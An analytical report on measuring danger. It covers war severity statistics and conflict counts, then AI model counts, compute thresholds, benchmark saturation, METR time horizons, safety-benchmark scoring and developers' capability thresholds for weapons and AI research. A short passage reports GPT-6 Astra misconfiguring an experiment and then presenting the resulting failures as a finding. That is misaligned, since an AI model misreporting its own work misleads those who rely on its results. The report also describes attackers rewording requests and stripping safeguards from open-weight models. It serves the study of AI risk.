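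Dangerous weapons can differ greatly in severity, but a plain count can still work if the mild and severe items increase and decrease together. Suppose the true danger is a weighted sum of ten standardised indicators, one with a weight of 1,000 and the others with a weight of 1. If the indicators are uncorrelated, an equally weighted total has a correlation of only 0.32 with the true danger. If every pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.7, the figure is 0.85, because the nine minor indicators then help predict the major one.

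A plain count of weapons doesn't standardise the numbers of each type, so the type that varies most in number dominates the count, even though it may be the mildest. A high correlation shows only that two measures rise and fall together, not that an arsenal with twice the score could do twice the harm.

### When a few cases do most of the harm

Even perfect weights can give a misleading total if severity is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the harm. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a case is worse than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible severity. A lower α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the mean severity is m × α/(α − 1), and the share of the total that the worst cases hold follows in three steps:

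- The worst fraction p of cases starts at severity h = m × p^(−1/α).
- Those cases have a mean severity of h × α/(α − 1), which is h/m times the overall mean.
- Their share of the total is therefore p × h/m = p^(1 − 1/α).

*On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) gives the same formula. The worst 1% of cases account for about 5% of the total when α is 3 and about 46% when α is 1.2.

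If 100 events have a minimum severity of 1 and an α of 1.2, their long-run mean severity is 6 and their expected total is 600. The largest event alone exceeds 300 in one sample out of ten and 2,100 in one out of a hundred. A single event can therefore increase the total severalfold, even though the underlying danger hasn't changed.

Most samples underestimate average severity. The worst 0.1% of events account for 32% of the long-run total, but about 90% of samples of 100 events contain none of them. The average severity in those samples is about 4.1, compared with a long-run average of 6. Taleb and Douady found that small samples also understate how concentrated the harm is. With an α of 1.1, the worst 1% of cases account for 66% of the total, but in simulated samples of 1,000 cases they accounted for 41% on average.

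A count can be much steadier than a severity total. If events happen independently and average 100 a year, the standard deviation of the yearly count is 10, or 10% of the mean, however severe the events are. But with an α of 3, the standard deviation of the severity total is only about 12% of its mean, so an analyst would gain almost no stability by counting and would lose all the information about severity.

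### The size of wars

Wars are a good test because historians have recorded them for centuries. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new war started every 1.9 years on average, and the gaps were consistent with a constant rate. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000 to 16.6 million in the Second World War. The median was 7,900, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), so the Second World War had about 2,100 times as many battle deaths as the median war.

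The share formula does not apply because the tail is too heavy. In the notation used here, Clauset's estimate of α is 0.53. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) estimates it at about 0.67, using 565 conflicts over two thousand years. A Pareto distribution with α below 1 has an infinite mean, which is impossible for war deaths because no war can kill more people than are alive.

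Cirillo and Taleb therefore set an upper limit of 7.2 billion deaths, the world's population at the time, and calculated the mean that the fitted tail implies below that limit. They first scaled each death toll to that population. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on that scale, the average in the record was 17.7 million, but the implied true mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other thresholds, the ratio was between 1.9 and 2.9.

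This correction depends on the fitted curve holding for wars much larger than any on record. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the world's population. The exact limit matters less, since raising it to 9 billion increases the implied mean by only 9%.

Both studies address the "long peace", the idea that war has become rarer or less deadly since 1945. In Cirillo and Taleb's unscaled data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one are weak evidence of change. Clauset counted only wars in the top quarter by size, which had at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

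The apparent improvement could be luck. When Clauset kept the dates of the wars and drew their sizes at random from the historical record, 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful as the recent one. The recent pattern would have to last about another century before we could distinguish it statistically from luck. Clauset can rule out a dramatic change, but not a smaller one.

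The steady count of all wars does not settle the matter either, because it is steady partly as a result of ignoring severity, and it counts the Second World War as one war. Dividing deaths by world population can also change the result. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found a decline only after making that adjustment. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. The adjusted figure is still the right one for measuring an average person's risk of dying in battle, while the unadjusted figure is right for measuring how many people die.

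### Which numbers people can agree on

A count is often easier to check than a severity total. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts conflicts that involve at least one state, and estimates deaths from organised violence of all kinds. It reported 61 conflicts and nearly 160,000 deaths for 2024 (UCDP, 2025). A year later, PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo that uses the same data, put the 2024 deaths at 188,000, about 18% higher. The count seems to have changed much less. Rustad (2026) writes in *Conflict Trends* that the 65 conflicts in 2025 were six more than in any earlier year, which implies that the 2024 count had been revised from 61 to at most 59.

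Weighting deaths by type would add to the uncertainty. UCDP could identify 2% of the people killed in the Gaza war as members of a warring party and 48% as civilians. Anyone who gave extra weight to civilian deaths would have to guess the status of the other half.

But counts agree only if the people counting use the same unit. Gielow (2025), in *Mortes na Guerra da Ucrânia disparam 135% em um ano, aponta estudo*, reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies found 36 active conflicts in the year to June 2025, about 40% fewer than UCDP's figure for either 2024 or 2025. The institute's total of 239,787 deaths lies between UCDP's totals for the two years, so the severity totals agreed better than the counts did. One likely reason is that UCDP splits the fighting in some countries into several conflicts, such as the five civil conflicts it recorded in Myanmar in 2025.

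Severity weights give an analyst more ways to reach a preferred conclusion. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine world’s deadliest conflict in 2025 despite US-brokered peace talks, analysis finds* describes an index from ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence. ACLED estimates that the war in Ukraine killed about 78,000 people in 2025, more than any other conflict. Yet Ukraine ranks 11th in the index, behind Myanmar, which had about 15,100 deaths, because the index also includes danger to civilians, how much of the country is affected and the number of armed groups. All four factors are reasonable things to measure, so a critic could not easily tell whether an analyst had chosen the weights to get a particular ranking.

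Equal weights can help when people disagree for political reasons. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that stopped attackers better, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Dawes recounts how two researchers asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones and found a bullet better than the existing one at stopping people and less likely to injure them. All sides accepted it. The weights were less neutral than they looked, because the two kinds of risk were almost perfectly correlated and together had two-thirds of the weight.

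### Compromises and their costs

An analyst can report frequency and severity separately, as Clauset does by giving the rate at which wars begin and the distribution of their sizes. Readers can then see which of the two has changed. However, this approach doesn't produce a single figure for ranking dangers, and combining the two later requires an assumption about whether frequent events are also milder.

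A thresholded count includes only events above a chosen severity. This excludes the trivial cases that can make a plain count unstable. Rustad notes that the number of conflicts between non-state groups fluctuates because many are small and flare up only occasionally. But a thresholded count ignores differences in severity above the threshold. In Clauset's count of large wars, a war with 27,000 battle deaths counts the same as the Second World War. Higher thresholds also leave fewer events, which makes the count noisier. If conflicts arise independently, a count of 65 has a standard deviation of about 12%, compared with 28% for a count of 13.

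Taking the logarithm of each severity keeps one disaster from dominating the total. For 100 events from a Pareto distribution, the average logarithm (with the minimum severity set to 1) typically varies by about 10% from sample to sample, even when α is 1.2. This average is useful for seeing whether the typical event is getting worse, but adding up logarithms is a bad way to measure total harm. Clauset and colleagues point out that one war with 500,000 deaths is clearly worse than ten with 5,000 each, yet the base-10 logarithms sum to 5.7 for the one large war and 37 for the ten small ones.

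Fitting the tail is the only one of these methods that estimates harm from events worse than any in the sample. Taleb and Douady recommend estimating α first and then using it to calculate the worst cases' share of the total. But the result is very sensitive to α. With 100 events and a true α of 1.2, the standard error is about 0.12. The true long-run mean is 6, but an estimate of α one standard error too high (1.32) gives a mean of 4.1, and an estimate one standard error too low (1.08) gives 13.5.

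The last option is to show several measures together. The table uses 2025 figures from Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) and Rustad, and the latest available figures for 2024.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts involving a state | No more than 59 | 65 | At least +10% |
| Wars (at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year) | 11 | 13 | +18% |
| Conflicts between states | 4 | 8 | +100% |
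| Conflicts between non-state groups | 79 | 75 | −5% |
| Deaths from all organised violence | 188,000 | 244,600 | +30% |
| Deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians | 13,900 | 76,500 | More than +400% |

The last row rose so much mainly because of massacres in one Sudanese city, El Fasher. The number of conflicts doesn't show these massacres, but a reader who saw only the last row might think that attacks on civilians had increased fivefold everywhere. The drawback of a table like this is that people can quote only the row that suits them.

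### Choosing a measure

1. If the decision depends on the number of items, such as how many sites need guards, use a count.
2. If it depends on harm, compare the likely error in the weights with the real difference in mean severity. Use a count if the error is larger. Use a weighted total if the error is smaller and no single item dominates.
3. If severities differ by factors of ten or more but the evidence supports only a rough sorting, count the items above two or three thresholds, and choose the thresholds before looking at the results.
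4. If one or two past events make up much of the total, report frequency and severity separately, and do not treat a change in the total as a trend. Fit the tail if the decision needs a long-run average, and give the range of plausible results.
5. If sensitivity analysis shows that reasonable measures disagree about which danger is larger, publish the competing results with the assumption that divides them.

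## What do counts of AI models and benchmark passes reveal about danger?

AI models have no equivalent of yield, so governments and researchers often count models instead, or the test questions a model answers correctly. The people who designed these counts mostly wanted to track technical progress, and a model can improve on a test without becoming more dangerous.

### Model releases

A count of AI models released in a year depends on the criteria for including them. Epoch AI calls a model "notable" if, for example, it beat the previous best result on a recognised benchmark or gathered more than 1,000 citations. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used this label to compare countries, counting 40 models from the United States and 15 from China in 2024. The same report found that the best Chinese models had nearly caught up with the best American ones on several major benchmarks,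 a much smaller gap than the counts alone would suggest.

A requirement based on computing power also admits very different models. A common estimate of the operations used in training is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations. That exceeds the 10²³ threshold for Epoch AI's "large-scale" label. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50 times as much compute, but each model adds one to the count of large-scale models.

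Hundreds of small models are not equivalent to one frontier model, because having more of them may not help with a task that needs an ability none of them has. The number of models also limits an attacker far less than the number of warheads does, because a warhead can be used only once, while a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time.

The number of capable models matters more for control. Each developer with a dangerous model has to keep its safeguards working, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A useful count would therefore cover only models above a set level of ability and list the open-weight ones separately.

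### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute, much like a possession indicator, to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts it above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

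Fixed compute thresholds cover more models as computing gets cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028. They expected only about 14 to 16 new models a year to exceed a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. Most of the growth in the number of models above the fixed threshold would come from models well behind the frontier.

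Compute thresholds can also miss capable models, for three main reasons:

- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a 32-billion-parameter model, which then scored 73% on a mathematics competition where OpenAI's o1-mini scored 64%. Even the stronger model that supplied the answers had taken only about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold.
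- **Reasoning at run time.** Many models answer harder questions if they spend longer reasoning first, which adds nothing to their training compute. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* labels scores with the reasoning effort used, such as "medium" or "high", because the same model can perform differently at each setting.
- **Efficiency.** In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take an eighth as much two years later, and would no longer reach the threshold.

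Lawmakers can fix some of this. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The EU can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses none. Developers can also calculate compute before training begins, which is an advantage over any test of ability.

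### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions that a model gets right, so every question counts equally. The percentage is most informative when the model gets about half of them right. Suppose a test has 100 equally difficult questions, and the chance of a correct answer, p, rises with ability along an S-shaped logistic curve. The standard error of the estimated ability, in units of log-odds, is

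1 / √(100 × p × (1 − p)).

This gives 0.20 when p is 50% and 0.71 when p is 98%, so the estimate is about 3.6 times less precise near the top. A score of 100% sets no upper limit on ability.

Leading models are now in this range on some tests that were recently very hard. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's best model scored below 10% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark in early 2026, and its successor Fable 5 scored 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% on the same tier and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A later model twice as good at hacking could not score higher on ExploitBench.

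Test designers can delay the problem by including questions that range from easy to hard. But as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test of fixed length then has few questions at each difficulty level, so its results are noisier. The number of benchmarks that models have "passed" has a similar weakness, because it depends on how many tests researchers wrote and how hard they made them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

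Epoch AI's composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI describes a version that combined 41 benchmarks. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Not every model needs to have taken every test.
2. Assume that the expected score of model m on benchmark b is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability.
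3. Find the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together. Models that took two benchmarks show which of the two is harder.
4. Convert the capabilities to a convenient scale.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 would be expected to score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The two middle ten-point steps in capability each raise the expected score by 38 percentage points, while the two outer steps each raise it by only 10.

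This kind of model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* describes a simple version, the Rasch model, in which every question has the same slope. If that assumption holds, the number of correct answers contains all the information the test gives about an AI model's ability. Two AI models that each got 60 questions right on the same test would receive the same ability estimate, even if one had answered harder questions. Difficulty matters when the AI models took different tests, because 60% on a hard test indicates more ability than 60% on an easy one.

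The Epoch Brief of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record index value of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress. The five-point gap doesn't measure how much more harm the newer model could do.

Scores on an index can also change because its tests change. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, revised its index twice within a week of GPT-6 Astra's release. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra 66 to 61 in the first version and 57 to 55 in the second, and tied with it at 53 in the third. The revisions added tests and dropped one that the models had saturated. Anyone who compared the first and last scores without noticing the revisions might have thought that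 both models had got worse.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, weights tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

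P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon depends on how much reliability the user needs. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts at the 48-hour task, and could tell which one had worked, would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The 50% horizon therefore understates the danger from that attacker and overstates the danger from one who would be caught after a single mistake.

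METR's 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, which Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes as the upper edge of the benchmark's range.

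Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a fixed amount doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the historical growth in time horizons.

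The tasks are also unusually tidy. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. A model that can do a day's programming without help clearly has an ability that earlier models lacked, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. But the omissions are serious for estimating danger, because a real attack may have to overcome defenders and survive errors.

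METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential in some areas, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

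### Difficulty is not severity

Solving a research problem in mathematics can be extremely hard but usually harms nobody. Writing a convincing scam message is much easier and can cost the victim their savings. A measure that weights tasks by difficulty would count the mathematics far more heavily.

Safety benchmarks come closer to measuring severity because they test for harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for violence, but most still produce a simple count. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

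They use Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to illustrate the problem. They took the share of harmful requests it refused from a benchmark, and the share of queries in each category from a collection of real conversations. Multiplying the share of queries in a category by the share of harmful requests not refused estimates how often the model would answer a harmful request in ordinary use.

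| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful requests answered per 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(The paper prints 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but its formula gives the figures in the table.)

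All four refusal rates are above 80%, but the frequencies in the last column differ by a factor of about 800. Violence has the lowest refusal rate, but sexual content has the highest frequency. These estimates assume that people's real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, which may not be true. They also leave out severity. Self-harm would be a larger problem than sexual content if each self-harm failure did, on average, more than about 800 times as much harm.

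In another example, Yu and colleagues convert a failure rate into an expected cost. GPT-4 Turbo failed a copyright test 0.6% of the time. They assume that 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get round its safeguards, that 0.2% of failures lead to legal action, and that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year. With average damages of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year. With damages of $2.9 million, their high-severity case, it would rise to about $1.3 million at the same failure rate.

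Models with the same score can also differ in potential harm because they have different numbers of users. In a test of how well models respond to American teenagers in distress, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the required standard in 12.5% of responses about suicide attempts. Yet Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the relevant users and Claude 3%. Per conversation, the estimate was about 50% higher for Claude. The larger total can help decide where improvements would help the most teenagers, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol gives worse answers.

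### Average and worst-case scores

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) shows how a safety score depends on the method used to summarise the evidence. Its dashboard uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of human control. The researchers reworded each request in several ways and also placed it in a realistic work setting. The average score uses all these versions, while the worst-case score uses only the model's least safe response to each item. Higher scores mean safer responses.

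| Model | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |

All 18 models scored 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case than on average. The two OpenAI models in the table swapped ranks, but the differences are too small to matter. Gemma and Llama tied on average, but Llama was 14 points less safe in the worst case, so its failures are spread over more of the items.

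The worst-case score is a better guide than the average to what a determined attacker could get, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. The average is better for someone who asks once. But a worst-case score falls as researchers try more versions of a request, so it can't be compared with one from a test that tried fewer. If a model were given five versions and responded safely to each 90% of the time, independently, it would respond safely to all five only 59% of the time. Some of the fall may also come from rewording that changed the harm being tested. In a blind check, a human rater found that 83% of the sampled versions still tested the same harm as the original.

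The dashboard can also treat a model's general ability as part of the danger. It combines the safety score, s, with a capability score, c, in a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The reader chooses w. GPT-5.6 Sol has an average safety score of 83.7 and, according to TRT Haber, a capability score of 47. If w is 0.5, its combined score is 67, while a weaker model with a safety score of 72 and a capability score of 10 would get 80. Once w is above about 0.22, the weaker model ranks as less dangerous even though it behaves less safely. That ranking is sensible if the weaker model's bad answers are too poor to help anyone, but general ability is only a rough guide to how much a particular answer would help.

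### Which way the measures err

Benchmark results can exaggerate what a model can do outside the test. Epoch AI tested this by giving models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the October results, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November.

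| Round | Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Score on Epoch AI's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

In November the two leading models were almost tied on the index but 17 points apart on the tasks. OpenAI's model had improved on the index since October without scoring any higher on the tasks. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard. The October round had only 11 tasks, so a 17-point gap could partly reflect which tasks Epoch AI happened to choose.

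A high score on such tasks can hide a serious mistake. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader who counted completed steps would still give credit for most of that work.

OpenAI's internal records also suggest that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% time horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks several months earlier. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses evidence of this kind to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks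 are badly misleading. The trend is less reassuring, because the agents' completion rate on tasks of that length had doubled from 23% in March.

A general index can also hide strengths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract reasoning puzzles but barely better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. A model with an ordinary index value could be exceptionally good at one dangerous task.

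Mathematics offers a way to compare a plain count with one weighted by importance. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 problems in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9%. The 372 include both full and partial solutions, and the count doesn't show how much anyone cared about the problems.

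*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, instead ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a year. The 372 and the 32 overlap only partly, since the 372 covers a single model's output and the 32 covers everyone's results. Still, someone who dismissed the 372 as minor problems would have underestimated how quickly AI was changing mathematics.

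Mentions in papers measure how important a problem is to mathematicians, not how much harm its solution could do. A theorem about prime numbers and a method for breaking a common form of encryption would each add one to either total.

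## How is the severity of an AI capability estimated?

A benchmark score measures what a model can do in a test. To estimate how much harm the model could cause, an analyst also needs to know whom it would help and by how much, how many of those people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, how much damage a successful attack would do, and how often safeguards would stop them. AI developers mostly address severity by setting capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require extra safeguards. Researchers also run experiments to measure how much AI models help people, and build numerical models that combine all these factors.

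### From test score to expected harm

For deliberate misuse, a simple version of the chain is

added harm per year = N × p × (u − 1) × s × H

where

- N is the number of attacks that people attempt each year,
- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model,
- u is the uplift, the factor by which the model multiplies that chance,
- s is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets past the safeguards, and
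- H is the average harm from a successful attack.

The model's ability affects the estimate through u, which also depends on the user. A model that explains basic laboratory methods might help a novice a lot but barely help an expert. A full estimate would apply the formula to each kind of attacker and add up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups attempt an attack each year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 5,000 people. Using the model triples a group's chance, adding two in 1,000, but groups get past its safeguards only 10% of the time. The added harm is 20 × 0.001 × 2 × 0.1 × 5,000, or 20 deaths a year on average. This equals one extra successful attack every 250 years on average, so decades without one would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

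| Change to the example | Added deaths per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20 |
| 200 attempts instead of 20 | 200 |
| 50,000 deaths per success instead of 5,000 | 200 |
| Attackers get past safeguards 1% of the time | 2 |
| Attackers always get past safeguards | 200 |
| Uplift of 30 instead of 3 | 290 |

A tenfold change in any factor changes the severity estimate about tenfold, but a benchmark score is evidence about only one factor. The safeguards row matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards.

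The formula also leaves out people who attempt an attack only because the model exists. If 20 more groups decided to try, they would add 120 deaths a year in this example, six times as many as the uplift to the original 20 groups adds. The formula also does not suit a model that causes harm on its own initiative. An analyst would have to replace the attackers with the model's opportunities to do harm and its tendency to take them, and there is little history to base either estimate on.

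### How much harm is severe?

Before setting a threshold, a developer has to decide how large the harm, H, must be to matter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes catastrophic risks as risks of the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no general figure for severity. It is more specific about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it refers to events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

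The wording of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the formula. A model reaches the framework's main weapons threshold if its help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) criticised an earlier version for leaving "severe harm" undefined.

Other definitions are far apart:

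- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.
- Elon Musk's company xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, as Stelling and colleagues report.
- Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people.

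OpenAI's two documents set nearly identical capability levels, although they define harm differently. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, the harm threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial damage. Yet in both documents, a model reaches a biological capability level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. This suggests that OpenAI did not calculate the level from an amount of harm.

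### What triggers a threshold

The three developers' thresholds for weapons describe whom the model would help, and some also give a baseline for comparison.

| Developer | Ability that reaches the threshold | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people | No stated baseline |
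| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help for people with, for example, a science degree | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replacing rare specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, for a well-funded team | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

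In terms of the formula, these thresholds describe the attacker and roughly how bad H would be. They do not give the number of attempts or the chance of success, or define how much uplift counts as "meaningful" or "significant". In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower weapons level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. This level works as a coarse severity weight.

The thresholds for AI research are more precise. Anthropic's threshold can apply when AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress in AI capabilities. One of OpenAI's indicators for its Critical level is a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A lasting threefold speed-up would probably meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's indicator. Research speed is easier to measure than how much a model would help a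 terrorist, but it is much less directly connected to deaths or damage.

Developers also differ in what evidence they use:

- OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks that it sets in advance. If a model reaches one, an internal advisory group can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The group then makes an overall judgement, and the company's leaders decide what to do.
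- Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. These can draw on expert opinion as well as test results.
- Anthropic does not fix the tests in advance, because it thinks AI is changing too fast. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated officer judge whether the assessment is adequate.

A model can reach a level because the developer failed to show that it was safe. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that early tests and expert assessments of GPT-6 Astra could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. That level covers, among other things, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical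 model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. On 3 September, it released Astra with stronger protections and confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Anthropic has had similar trouble ruling out that a model has reached a given capability level. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but admitted that the decision relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

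A higher level does not always mean more expected harm. In the invented example, if a Critical model gave attackers an uplift of 30 but they got past its safeguards only 0.5% of the time, it would add about 15 deaths a year. A weaker model with an uplift of 3 and no safeguards would add 200. Counting the models that have reached Critical would wrongly rank the first model as more harmful.

### Uplift trials

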